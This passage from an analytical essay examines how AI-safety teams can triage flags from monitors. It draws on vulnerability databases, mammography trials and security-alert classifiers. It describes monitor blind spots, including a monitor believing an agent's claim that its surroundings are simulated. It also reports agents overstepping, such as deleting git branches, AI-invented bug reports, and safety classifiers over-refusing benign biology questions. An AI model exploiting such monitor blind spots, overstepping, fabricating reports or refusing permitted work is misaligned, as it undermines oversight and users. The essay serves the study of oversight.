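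Flags for an unfamiliar kind of failure wait indefinitely when familiar kinds fill the available hours every week. Dividing a flag's score by its review time makes this more likely, since people take longer to judge something they haven't seen before. Some teams might raise a flag's score the longer it waits, which works when the queue sometimes empties. Here 90 hours of flags arrive for every 40 hours of review, so the oldest flags would eventually take the top of the queue and the team would be back to reading in order of arrival.

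Guaranteeing a minimum number of reviews for each kind of finding takes less away from other reviews. Reading two message flags a week takes four hours, which the team would otherwise spend on eight deletions worth 24 points. If 30% of the message flags are real, the team has a 51% chance of finding a real one in the first week and an 88% chance within three weeks. The company would then raise its estimate of how many are real, and the flags would move up the ranking without the guarantee.

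A team can also check whether a ranking is useful. Ndichu and colleagues recommend grading it only on as many alerts as analysts can handle in a day, and comparing it with a ranking by severity alone. In the example, the score beats severity alone by 280 points to 180, though both figures rest on the example's own estimates. The test is only as good as its labels, and flags that nobody reads have no labels.

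### Reading a sample of what the ranking discards

A minimum for each kind of failure doesn't help catch failures that the software has misclassified. To find those, the team can reserve some time to read a random sample of the flags it would otherwise leave unread. If there are D such flags and the team finds x real failures in a sample of n, it can estimate that the D flags include about D × x / n real failures.

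In the earlier example with a million transcripts, the judge raises 10,089 flags and the reviewers can read 1,000 a week. If they read the 1,000 with the highest scores, they find about 60 of the 90 real failures and leave about 30 among the 9,089 discarded flags, or one in 300. If they then read 600 of the discarded flags at random and find two real failures, they would correctly estimate that the discarded flags contain 30, but that result is also compatible with anything from about 4 to about 110.

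A team needs to read fewer discarded flags to detect missed failures than to measure how common they are. If 1% of the discarded flags are real, a random sample of n contains none of them with probability 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. A team that reads 299 randomly chosen discarded flags therefore has at least a 95% chance of seeing a real failure if the rate is 1% or more. At 30 minutes each, this takes about 150 hours. To estimate a 1% rate to within half a percentage point, the team would need to read about 1,500 flags, which would take 750 hours.

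Even a 1% rate would mean about 91 real failures among the discarded flags, more than the 60 that the reviewers found. To have the same 95% chance of noticing the actual rate of one in 300, they would need to read about 900 discarded flags, nearly all of a week's capacity. Reading 50 a week would take 18 weeks, as long as nobody changed the ranking in the meantime. Anthropic regularly changes the filters on its internal monitoring, and each change would partly reset the count.

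"Miss rate" can also mean the share of all real failures that the ranking discards. A 1% rate in that sense is far harder to detect, because it would mean that only about one of the 90 real failures was among the 9,089 discarded flags. Reviewers would have to read 95% of those flags to have a 95% chance of finding it.

Reading a sample of 50 flags a week would take only 5% of the team's time. To make room, the team would skip the 50 lowest-ranked of the 1,000 flags it normally reads, which would probably have contained fewer than three real failures. The sample would turn up a discarded failure about every six weeks, and the team would learn fairly quickly if the ranking became much worse. Reviewers should get the sampled flags unlabeled and mixed into the ordinary queue, since people who know that a flag came from the bottom of the list will expect it to be harmless.

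A sample of 69 was enough for the inspectors to conclude that agreement was poor in their test of severity scores. Eight matched, so the true rate of agreement is probably between 6% and 21%. But if 1% of discarded flags were real failures, a team that read 69 of them would have only an even chance of finding one.

### What the National Vulnerability Database stopped analysing

In 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted a ranking of this kind and narrowed what it analyses. NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database, which imports every published CVE. Its analysts then "enrich" the entries, mainly by adding a severity score and a machine-readable list of affected products. Companies' security software uses the list to check whether they run anything vulnerable.

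The queue broke down in February 2024, when the contract for the analysts lapsed. NIST announced in May that it would clear the backlog by the end of September. The inspectors calculated that this required about 6,200 analyses a month, but the team had never completed more than 5,000. The backlog grew from about 13,000 in June 2024 to over 27,000 by the end of 2025. NIST (2026) reports that the analysts enriched nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but that submissions had risen 263% since 2020. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference, "Our ability to keep up is just not there" (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

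Since 15 April 2026, NIST has given priority to three groups of vulnerabilities. ITPro lists them as flaws that CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, knows attackers have exploited; flaws in software the federal government uses; and flaws in software that a presidential order defines as critical. NIST aims to analyse the first group within one business day. It still lists the rest, but labels them "lowest priority" and does not schedule them for analysis. It also moved the old backlog into the unscheduled category.

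Bos (2026), in *Two Months In*, counted 13,441 vulnerabilities added to the database between 15 April and 15 June. NIST gave priority to 8,342 of them, left the other 5,099 unscheduled, and had analysed 6,759, about half of the total. Bos calls the policy problematic and works for a company that sells competing data, but anyone can check the counts in public records. The typical wait for analysis fell from more than ten days in January to under two in June, though these figures exclude entries still waiting.

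The criteria are probably too broad for NIST's capacity. Priority entries arrived at about 4,200 a month, and analysts completed about 3,500 a month in their record year. In May the inspectors projected that the total for 2026 would pass 60,000 entries, and Abdullahi reported on 18 November that it had already passed 100,000. If NIST still gives priority to 62% of entries, about 62,000 priority entries have already arrived this year, about 50% more than the analysts handled in all of 2025.

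Prioritizing is also of limited use without a deadline. NIST had always put known exploited flaws first, but when the inspectors looked at 226 of them, they found that analysts had taken more than one weekday to analyze 34%. Federal agencies have two weeks to fix such flaws, so a delay of a few days uses up much of that time.

NIST concedes that its criteria may miss some high-impact vulnerabilities, and lets anyone request an analysis by email. Requests help with flaws that somebody already suspects are serious, but the people who most need an analysis don't yet know that the flaw affects them, so they are the least likely to ask. Analysts could also examine a random sample, which would not depend on requests. A sample of 299 of the 5,099 unscheduled entries would probably include at least one serious flaw if 1% of all the entries were serious. Examining it would take about 4% of the analysts'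 capacity over two months at the 2025 rate.

NIST says the ranking helps it cope while it builds better automated systems. *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the agency asked the public in August how to adapt the database to AI-powered vulnerability research.

### One judgement for many flags

Ranking changes which flags people read, while merging can reduce the number they need to read. Software groups flags that match on features that tend to go with a shared cause, such as the function in which a program crashed, the task an agent was doing or the command it ran. A reviewer judges one or a few flags from each group, and the decision applies to the rest. If the judge's 10,089 flags fell into 900 groups, a team that can read 1,000 flags a week could read one from every group in a week.

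Even two offices of the same government can duplicate a lot of work. CISA began enriching vulnerabilities itself in May 2024, while NIST was struggling. The inspectors found that by the end of 2025 both agencies had done the same task for the same vulnerability in at least 21,000 cases, sometimes through the same contractor. NIST's analysts tried to skip whatever CISA had finished, but CISA sometimes published its work while they were still working on theirs. To prevent this, a shared record has to show what people are working on as well as what they have completed.

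The inspectors estimated the waste at about $200,000, or under $10 per duplicated task. Merging duplicates saves much more when each judgement takes an engineer hours, as at curl, or when one cause produces a large share of the flags. In the San Francisco intensive-care units, replacing one patient's electrodes or changing a setting could have prevented thousands of alarms.

There is less evidence about software that does the grouping. Ndichu and colleagues classify 30 of their 87 core studies as work on combining related alerts, but the examples they compare in detail rely overwhelmingly on public test data. They recommend comparing such systems with a simple grouping rule, which would show whether the added complexity is justified.

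Grouping similar flags can hide a real failure among harmless ones. Suppose 30 flags look alike, but 29 are harmless and one is a real failure. A reviewer who opens three of them has a 10% chance of seeing the real one, and if she misses it, she closes all 30. If half were real, she would have almost a 90% chance of seeing at least one. A sensible rule is therefore to treat one confirmed failure as enough to show that a group needs work, but to require several checks before dismissing a large group. Once the team has a fix, it can rerun every case in the group, and any that still fail had a different cause.

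Merging should also record how many flags were combined. When five strangers report the same vulnerability in a week, it is easy to find, and attackers will probably find it too. A maintainer who sees only one merged report would miss a good reason to fix that flaw first.

### Proof from the sender

A project can require each report to include evidence that a machine can check, such as an input that crashes the program. The project's computers run the input, and a person opens the report only if the program crashes. The sender has to build the test, and running it takes a little of the project's computing time.

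The project must run the test itself, because a sender can invent a debugging session, as Stenberg found at curl. An AI model can make up a written account of a crash as easily as any other text. Honest senders now have little trouble meeting the requirement, because AI tools are better than older tools at building test cases and reproducing bugs, according to Stenberg.

Proving that a bug exists doesn't show that it matters. In Anthropic's scans, 31% of the real bugs turned out to be less serious than the model had rated them, and a rule requiring a working test would have let them through.

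A proof requirement can also turn away real problems. Suppose it removed the 2,400 reports a month that leave Microsoft with nothing to fix and saved an hour on each, but also blocked one in ten of the 7,600 genuine reports because the sender could not produce a working test. Microsoft would save 2,400 hours and miss 760 real problems, or one for about every three hours saved. Most security teams would spend three hours to learn about a real problem. A better rule would put reports without proof in a slower queue and have reviewers read a random sample of them.

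For AI systems, the equivalent proof is a transcript that someone can replay. Models behave differently from one run to the next, so a failure may be real even if one replay doesn't reproduce it. If a failure occurs in 5% of runs, ten replays have a 40% chance of showing it, so a company that discards whatever doesn't recur in ten would discard 60% of such failures. Reaching a 95% chance takes 59 replays. Replays use computing time rather than reviewers' time, so a company testing its own model can usually run that many.

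Replays work much less well for failures in live use. The result may depend on files, websites and other people's actions that have since changed, and a company cannot safely repeat the deletion of a customer's database. A user whose files have disappeared can rarely supply a reproducible test either, and requiring one would shift the work to the person who was harmed and is least able to do it.

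### Fewer submissions

The bluntest way to shorten a queue is to limit who may add to it. Ellis writes that this is now the most common response among bug-bounty programmes. Some restrict AI-assisted reports or researchers with a weak record, and others accept only one report at a time from each person. Some programmes have paused, closed or gone private.

Curl nearly eliminated invented reports by ending its reward for reports, and the total number of reports did not fall. Ending payments mainly deters people who report for the money, and people with real findings may have other reasons to report.

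Limits based on reputation cut more work but also lose more valid reports. Suppose newcomers send 6,000 of a programme's 10,000 reports and 10% of theirs are valid, while established researchers send the other 4,000 and half of theirs are valid. Excluding newcomers removes 60% of the reading and 23% of the valid reports (600 of 2,600). The loss could be smaller if established researchers find some of the same flaws. It could be larger because newcomers who can't submit have no way to build a reputation, and because established researchers can start sending unchecked AI output.

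Ellis accepts such limits as a stopgap but calls them "the wrong answer" in the long run. A known flaw is a risk whether or not the programme has time to review it, and turning away the person who found it leaves it in place. He would rather teach researchers to check their reports, and give them better tools to do it, than exclude them.

Limiting each sender to one report at a time is milder, since everyone can still take part. A sender with ten findings has to decide which matters most, and so does some of the ranking. But if each review takes a week, the programme will not receive the tenth finding for nine weeks, and the sender may have ranked the findings badly. A programme can reduce this risk by lifting the limit for anyone whose first reports prove valid, and for any finding that attackers are already using.

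Quotas do the least harm inside a company, where they limit the company's own detectors rather than people who might take offence. If a new monitor starts to raise 5,000 flags a day, a cap stops it from crowding out the others while an engineer works out why. The company can store the excess flags and sample them later, which a programme cannot do with reports it never received.

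## AI as first reader

Scores, groups and quotas determine which flags people read without anyone first opening the transcripts behind them. A second AI model can read each flagged transcript, close the flags it judges harmless and pass the rest to people. The security company Sophos already uses software to close most of its alerts before an analyst sees them. According to the fourth premise of the bottleneck argument, this kind of sorting brings back the need to trust AI, which human review is meant to remove.

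### A second model in the running example

In the example with a million transcripts, the first judge raises 10,089 flags, 90 of them real, and reviewers who read 1,000 at random find about nine failures. Suppose a second model reads all the flagged transcripts and keeps 90% of the real flags and 5% of the false ones. It passes on 581 flags, of which 81 are real. The reviewers can read them all in about 290 hours, a little more than half their week, and they find 81 failures instead of nine. Sorting the original flags by score and reading the top 1,000 would have found about 60.

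If the company then scans two million transcripts, 1,162 flags reach the reviewers, who still read 1,000 and find about 139 failures. Doubling the scanning added nothing without the second model, but now it adds 58 failures a week. The team reaches its reading limit again at about 1.7 million transcripts, and beyond that it finds about 139 failures a week however much more the company scans. The second model has raised that ceiling fifteenfold.

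Keeping too many false flags reduces the number of failures found far more than dropping some real ones. If the second model kept only 80% of the real flags, the reviewers would find 72 failures instead of 81. If it kept 20% of the false flags instead of 5%, it would pass on 2,081 flags, more than the reviewers have time to read, and they would find 39 failures. The reviewers can read everything passed on only if the model keeps no more than about 9% of the false flags.

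### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The strongest field evidence that software can sort cases before people review them, without missing serious ones, comes from medicine. European breast-screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, and many countries are short of radiologists. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes MASAI, a randomised trial of an arrangement that needs less of radiologists' time.

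Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to ordinary double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, commercial software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious spots on the images, but the radiologists had instructions to switch the marks on only after finishing their reading.

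Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, while the number of women they recalled unnecessarily barely changed. These results did not show how many cancers AI-supported screening had missed. To measure that, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years.

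| Result | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The trial by Gommers and colleagues was designed to show that interval cancers would be at most 20% more common with AI. The best estimate was 12% fewer, with a plausible range from 35% fewer to 18% more. The results therefore ruled out a large increase in missed cancers but not a small one.

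The gain in sensitivity came mainly from finding cancers earlier. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed about 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other, counting both screening and the interval afterwards. Most of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and a few might never have caused trouble. The AI group also had about 11 fewer interval cancers, but that could be chance. Still, finding cancers early is the purpose of screening, and the two groups had the same number of low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which are among the most likely to be harmless.

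MASAI is weaker evidence for the second model in the running example than its headline figures suggest, because a radiologist read every examination and the software decided only which ones got a second reading. The second model closes 94% of the flags without human review.

Researchers have mostly estimated the effect of closing cases unread by running AI software on old examinations. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* used 99,489 examinations from Norway's screening programme. If the software had closed everything that scored 1 to 5, radiologists would have had 55% fewer examinations to read, but the unread examinations would have included 15 of the 688 cancers they had found (2.2%). Closing scores up to 7 would have cut the work by 71% and left 3.1% of the cancers unread. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification*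 found that a larger share of cancers would be missed for a similar reduction in work, in a collection where about a quarter of the 2,652 examinations showed cancer. Halving the workload there missed 7% of the cancers that readers would have caught, while a lower threshold cut the work by 17% and missed 1%.

A cautious threshold can stop being cautious when the software is used in a new place. Transpara's makers had calibrated it to give about a tenth of examinations each score, but in MASAI only 7.2% scored 10. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography system needed its threshold reset when it ran at 12 British sites, because the data differed from earlier data. An AI company changes its assistant every few months, so it would face this problem with each release.

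### Finding out what the software missed

The Swedish researchers could count misses because a missed cancer usually grows until someone diagnoses it. They identified cancers from tissue samples and the regional cancer registry, which doesn't depend on how the software or the radiologist read the image.

AI safety rarely has a later diagnosis to show what the first reader missed. When a judge closes a transcript in which an assistant misled a user, the user may never realise it, and nobody keeps a register of people misled by assistants. Two specialists who read the same transcript may disagree about whether it shows a failure. Even the victims of a break-in may not notice it, as Anthropic learned in July. The company then searched 481 million transcripts with Claude as first reader, and no later diagnosis will reveal what Claude missed.

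The problem is worse when failures are rare. The double-reading group in the MASAI trial had 262 cancers among about 53,000 women. If one transcript in 10,000 contained a failure, a company would need 2.6 million transcripts in its comparison group to have as many failures. People would have to read all of them to find out which ones contained failures, which would take more than 600 working years at 30 minutes per transcript.

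A few kinds of AI failure leave reliable traces. Checking the disk shows whether a file exists after an agent has run, and server logs show whether the agent reached a machine it had no permission to use. Companies also know the right answer for failures they have planted, though these cover only the kinds that somebody thought of.

### Models that triage security alerts

Security teams resemble AI companies more closely, because an attack they miss may go unnoticed for months. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes the software that Sophos uses. AACT is a conventional statistical classifier, not a language model. It predicts whether an analyst would open an investigation, mainly from how often analysts investigated similar alerts in the past day, week and month. If the prediction falls below a threshold, the software closes the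 alert.

Over six months of live use, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them. Turcotte and colleagues put its false-negative rate at 1.36%. Two of the three researchers work for Sophos, which sells the service. In one six-month data set, analysts investigated 161,886 alerts, so at that rate the software would have wrongly closed about 2,200. The damage may be smaller than that number suggests, because the investigated alerts belonged to 30,194 investigations, an average of more than five each, so an analyst would often have seen another alert about the same attack. But an alert counts as wrongly closed only if an analyst would have investigated it, so the rate leaves out attacks that analysts would also have dismissed.

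In that data set, AACT closed about 70% of the alerts that did not lead to an investigation. If the second model in the running example did the same and lost 1.36% of the real flags, it would pass on about 3,090 flags, and the reviewers would find 29 failures a week, three times as many as with no second model but far fewer than 81. Sophos could have closed more alerts by accepting more misses, so the 70% reflects how much risk it chose to take as well as the limits of the software.

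Offline tests give better results than live use. On a public collection of 2.7 million alerts from simulated networks, AACT closed 95% of the alerts and missed 9% of the malicious ones. A simple rule based only on how often each type of alert had been malicious before closed just as many and missed 12%. Since the simple rule did nearly as well, the data are probably much tidier than a real company's.

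In *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested AIDR, a system of language models that specialise in different types of attack. On held-out alerts from the same collection as its training data, AIDR caught 93.5% of the high-risk alerts and wrongly raised 9.8% of the low-risk ones, compared with 12.5% for a slower model that reasons at length. A second reader with AIDR's error rates would let the reviewers in the running example find 79 failures. But on network records from a source AIDR had never seen, it caught 68.3%. Training on 500 records from the new source raised this to 80.1%, and a further technique raised it to 85.9%. An AI company looking for a new kind of failure would not have 500 labelled examples of it. Zhao and colleagues also estimate that AIDR's fewer false alarms would save 260 analyst hours a year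 at 10,000 alerts a day, which implies that an analyst dismisses a false alarm in seconds.

Wei and colleagues tested their system, CORTEX, on several thousand recorded investigations from working security centres. Its agents divide up the gathering of evidence from logs and user records, and it escalates an alert if any agent finds reason to. CORTEX had a false-positive rate of 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for a single agent with the same tools. Wei and colleagues compute this rate over the alerts that a system called non-actionable, so it is hard to compare with rates from other studies. Their main results do not directly show how many actionable alerts CORTEX dropped, but they give an F1 score, an average of precision and recall, of 0.78 for those alerts. That score requires recall of at least 64%, so CORTEX may have dropped up to 36% of actionable alerts.

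| System and test | Alerts | Effect on workload | Real alerts lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AACT, live (Turcotte and colleagues) | 3.1 million at Sophos | Closed 61% | 1.36% |
| AACT, laboratory (Turcotte and colleagues) | 2.7 million from simulated networks | Closed 95% | 9% |
| AIDR, laboratory (Zhao and colleagues) | A collection of 100,000 | False alarms down from 12.5% to 9.8% | 6.5%, or 31.7% on unfamiliar data |
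| CORTEX, recorded cases (Wei and colleagues) | Several thousand investigations | False positives down from 24.9% to 14.2% | Between 0 and 36% |

Some laboratory evidence is even weaker. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) compares a language model with fixed rules on six invented alerts and concludes that the model can reduce missed detections. The rules caught three of the four true alerts (75% recall), and the model caught all four.

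Tests can also make the task easier by supplying the evidence. An earlier benchmark gave the system an alert together with the recorded network traffic it needed to examine. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) gives each system one alert and makes it search a running monitoring platform, as an analyst would. The paper argues that automated approaches do not yet reliably avoid both missed attacks and needless escalations.

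One answer is to set a hard limit on missed threats. *REFINE* (2026), from the Chinese internet company Baidu, describes agents that learn from analysts' decisions at a working security centre. The system may close more false alarms only if it still catches every high-risk alert in the set used to improve it. It met that condition for all four types of alert, and the competing methods did not. But the procedure requires a perfect score on that set, so the result is weak evidence of how well the system would handle new alerts.

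### When two models make the same mistake

The running example assumed that the second model judges false flags almost as accurately as ordinary harmless transcripts. But the harmless transcripts in the queue are the ones that fooled the first judge. If the first judge counted a moved folder as a deleted one, a similar model may do so too. Suppose both models misread half of the false flags for the same reason, and the second model correctly rejects 95% of the others. It would then keep about 5,250 false flags, and the reviewers' yield would fall from 81 failures to 15.

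Shared mistakes about real failures have a different effect. Suppose that in 20 of the 100 failures the agent states that its surroundings are simulated, and both models tend to believe it, as Anthropic's monitor did with Mythos 5. The first judge flags the other 80 failures and 10 of these 20, so its recall is still 90%. The second model keeps 72 of the 80 but only one of the 10.

| What the two models share | Real flags passed on | False flags passed on | Failures the reviewers find |
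|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81 | 500 | 81 |
| Half of the false alarms | 81 | 5,250 | 15 |
| A blind spot for one kind of failure | 73 | 500 | 73 |
| Both of these | 73 | 5,250 | 14 |
| Everything, because the second is a copy of the first | 90 | 9,999 | 9 |

Shared false alarms reduce the weekly total so much that a company would notice them quickly. The blind spot reduces it by only eight, which a company could mistake for an ordinary bad week, even though 19 of the 20 failures of one kind never reach a person. If a single fault in the assistant causes all 20, the company may keep shipping the assistant with that fault while the review team reports excellent results.

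The team's ordinary work does not correct this, because closed flags produce no human decisions. Sophos keeps AACT's own closures out of its training data so that the software does not learn from its own decisions. This is sensible, but it removed 728,834 of 1.2 million alerts, and the software learns only from the alerts it showed to someone. AACT also records an investigation rate of zero both for alert types with no recent history at a customer and for types that analysts always dismiss. Other inputs, such as how long ago the type last appeared, help it distinguish a new problem from an old nuisance, but a second model with only the confirmation rate could not make that distinction.

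Reviewers may also stop checking closed flags if they learn that the second model is usually right to close them. MASAI provides some reassurance about the opposite error, accepting the machine's flags too readily. The software put 655 examinations in its extra-high-risk group, and radiologists had instructions to recall those women unless the finding was obviously false, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. Deference to a low score is harder to detect, although the number of interval cancers suggests that it did no great harm.

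Hernström and colleagues think the radiologists may have got better at using the software as they learned what became of the women they recalled. Reviewers of transcripts seldom get such feedback. Chowdhury and Tanvir tried to measure how misleading confidence scores affect security analysts and found many more missed attacks, but no analysts took part. They assumed that analysts who see such scores escalate only alerts rated above 70%, instead of the default 50%. Raising the threshold on the same scores can only increase the number of missed attacks.

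### What reduces shared errors

A second model from a different developer helps to the extent that its errors differ from the first model's, which a company can measure. If each model misses 10% of planted failures and their errors are unrelated, both should miss the same failure about 1% of the time. If both miss the same 6%, they share most of their mistakes. Mammography suggests that human and machine errors overlap only partly. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Transpara correctly classifies about half of interval cancers, which screening had failed to find. Google's system caught a quarter of them in the British data. Two language models trained on much the same text probably share more errors than a radiologist and an image classifier do.

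A different second model also can't catch failures the first one missed, because it reads only the flagged transcripts. The company could have it read the 989,911 unflagged transcripts too, but if it wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would add almost 9,900 false flags to the queue and catch at most ten more failures.

When a verdict comes with evidence that can be checked, reviewers don't have to decide whose opinion to trust. If the second model closes a flag because the assistant moved the drafts to a backup folder, it can name the folder, and a short script can confirm that the files are there. The script doesn't share a language model's blind spots. The reports that CORTEX writes link each verdict to the records its agents retrieved, and AIDR gives three to five short reasons. Such evidence also saves time on the flags that reach people. If it cut the review of each flag from 30 minutes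 to ten, the 581 flags would take 97 hours instead of 290. But many dismissals rest on a judgement, such as that a reply wasn't manipulative, which no script can check.

Reviewers can protect their own judgement by reading the transcript before they see the model's verdict, as the Swedish radiologists did by looking at the scans before they saw the software's marks. This takes longer than confirming a summary, so it uses up some of the time that better evidence saves.

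Another approach hands people the cases that the machine is least fit to decide. Researchers call this learning to defer. A system learns from past decisions where it tends to be wrong and where people tend to be wrong, and passes a case on when a person is likely to do better. When a team can take only a fixed number of cases, the value of handing over a flag is

gain = cost of a mistake × (chance that the model is wrong − chance that the person is wrong)

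and the team should take the flags with the largest gain until its time runs out.

Choosing the flags where human review would prevent the most harm can differ a great deal from choosing the flags the model is least certain about. Suppose reviewers have time for 100 more flags. The model misjudges about 30% of flagged insults, and people misjudge 28%, because they disagree about what counts as an insult. The model misjudges about 10% of flagged deletions, and people misjudge about 1%. The model is much less certain about the insults, but reviewing 100 of them would prevent about two mistakes, while reviewing 100 deletions would prevent about nine. The gap widens if misjudging a deletion also does more harm.

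Chowdhury and Tanvir's framework shows how a rule for escalating uncertain alerts can fail to add any protection. Its cost rule escalates every alert with at least a 9% chance of being an attack. As a safety measure, it also escalates alerts it considers uncertain, meaning those with an estimated chance between 45% and 55%. The cost rule already covers all of these, so the safety measure never changes a decision. When missing an attack is much worse than raising a false alarm, the alerts that are hardest to decide on are ones that look probably harmless.

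Fixed cut-offs also don't adjust to the number of alerts. AIDR sends an alert to a general-purpose model or to a person when the component that sorts alerts by type is less than 60% confident. This may happen to few alerts on an ordinary day, but it could happen to many after a change in the customer's network, while the number of analysts stays the same. A team with fixed capacity therefore has to let the cut-off move, so it closes more doubtful cases unread on the most unusual days, when human judgement is most valuable. It must also know how accurate its reviewers are on each type of flag, but it may not have the data, and their accuracy may change when they are tired. The method is also new to security work. Ndichu and colleagues relaxed their entry rules for preprints to include a 2025 study of it in their survey.

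Learning to defer doesn't help with a blind spot, because the model is confident when it is wrong. To find blind spots, reviewers have to read some closed flags at random. The second model leaves them time for about 427 more flags a week. In the version of the example with the blind spot, nine of the 9,516 closed flags are failures that both models tend to miss. If the reviewers spent the extra time on closed flags chosen at random, they would find one of the nine about every two and a half weeks. If they recognised it as a new kind of failure rather than an isolated slip, the company could search for others like it. The ten that the first judge never flagged are among 989,911 transcripts. If the reviewers spent the same hours on a random sample of those, they would find one about every four and a half years.

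## Uses of flags that need no person for each one

AI companies use some flags without anyone reading them. A flag can stop a request automatically, help to train a model, or contribute to an estimate of how common a problem is. These uses challenge the second premise of the bottleneck argument, which was that a flag adds oversight only if a person judges it and someone acts on the judgement.

### Blocking requests and actions

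*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It checks every exchange with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already produced that activity while answering. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate language model reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to refuse. The probe and the language model make fewer of the same errors than two language models do.

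In a month-long trial on live traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of queries to the language model, and the system marked 0.05% for refusal. For a million queries, that would mean 55,000 second checks and 500 refusals. People would need 27,500 hours to do those checks at 30 minutes each. The system would wrongly refuse at most 500 harmless queries in a million, and presumably fewer, since some refusals would be correct. The judge in the earlier example raised almost 10,000 false flags in a million transcripts.

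Red-teamers then spent about 1,700 hours making about 198,000 attempts to get past the system, and found one serious weakness. This is good evidence that automatic blocking can prevent failures without a reviewer, although nobody knows how many real attackers it has stopped.

The harm from wrong blocks is harder to assess because it falls on users. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that its hacking classifiers also have a "safety margin", meaning they block requests the company knows are probably harmless. On most of Anthropic's products, a blocked user gets an answer from a less capable model instead. This makes a false alarm less harmful, so under the rule for setting thresholds the company can justify blocking on weaker evidence.

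Anthropic says these fallbacks happen in under 5% of sessions (The Hacker News, 2026). That figure includes correct blocks, so it is an upper limit on the share of sessions with a false alarm. It is also an average, and specialists get false alarms much more often. An earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), wrongly flagged 1.5% of one set of chemistry questions but 26% of a harder set. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56%, apparently because of its safeguards.

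The trade-off also varies a lot between models. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked models to screen biological sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to engage with 83% of the toxins and 38% of the benign sequences, while Claude Opus 4.8 declined 76% and 7%. A biologist working with harmless sequences would have met more than five times as many refusals from Sonnet 5 as from Opus 4.8.

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the company charges for requests that its biology classifier refuses before the model has written anything, to discourage coordinated attacks. Some users therefore pay for requests that were refused by mistake. The company does not charge for early refusals in hacking, where mistakes are more common. The classifiers also check files and search results that the model reads, so text that the user never wrote can trigger a block.

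Users can report a wrong block only if they can see it. Anthropic at first hid the Fable 5 safeguards that limited help with developing advanced AI models. After complaints, it apologised and told Fortune (2026) that it would make them visible. Hiding a safeguard leaves the company with fewer complaints to review, but it also prevents users from reporting the false alarms that the company most needs to know about.

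Whether a block was wrong depends partly on the rules. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer interventions per session from the hacking safeguards than with Fable 5. This is partly because Anthropic now allows the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which it used to block. Some of the improvement therefore came from people changing the rules rather than from the classifier making fewer mistakes.

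### Blocking what an agent does

The same approach can stop an agent's actions. Anthropic's log of incidents in which its coding agent went further than the user intended includes deleted git branches (separate lines of work on a piece of code). In August 2026 the company made a classifier the default replacement for approval prompts on several of its plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). The classifier checks each action before the agent takes it, so it could in principle stop a deletion like the one at PocketOS.

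gu-log (2026), a blog, summarises Anthropic's tests. The first stage of the classifier wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real actions, and the full system only 0.4%. However, the second stage also released actions that the first had rightly stopped. On 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true share for the full system could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

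Even a 0.4% false-positive rate will interrupt people often, since an agent that takes 200 harmless actions in a session has a 55% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once. But a classifier that misses 17% of oversteps is still much better than a user who approves everything.

A harder test gave much worse results. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an experiment that placed the agent's permitted targets right next to forbidden ones. The classifier missed 81% of the 142 unauthorised actions and blocked 20% of the 111 permitted ones. The experiment used borderline cases, so these rates don't contradict Anthropic's. They suggest the classifier works much better on obvious oversteps than on those where the user's wishes are unclear.

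OpenAI has added monitoring for its Astra model that can stop activity that looks unauthorised. The company warns that this may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work that doesn't appear to involve cybersecurity (quoted by Kelly on the blog of the software vendor Waxell).

The second premise is therefore false as worded. Automatic blocks add oversight when a written rule can describe the failure and a wrong block does little harm. People still decide what to block, but each decision covers many cases.

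### Training on AI judgements

Developers can also use flags to change how a model behaves. An AI judge scores thousands of the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Nobody reads most of the scores. People write the rules that the judge applies and check samples of its verdicts.

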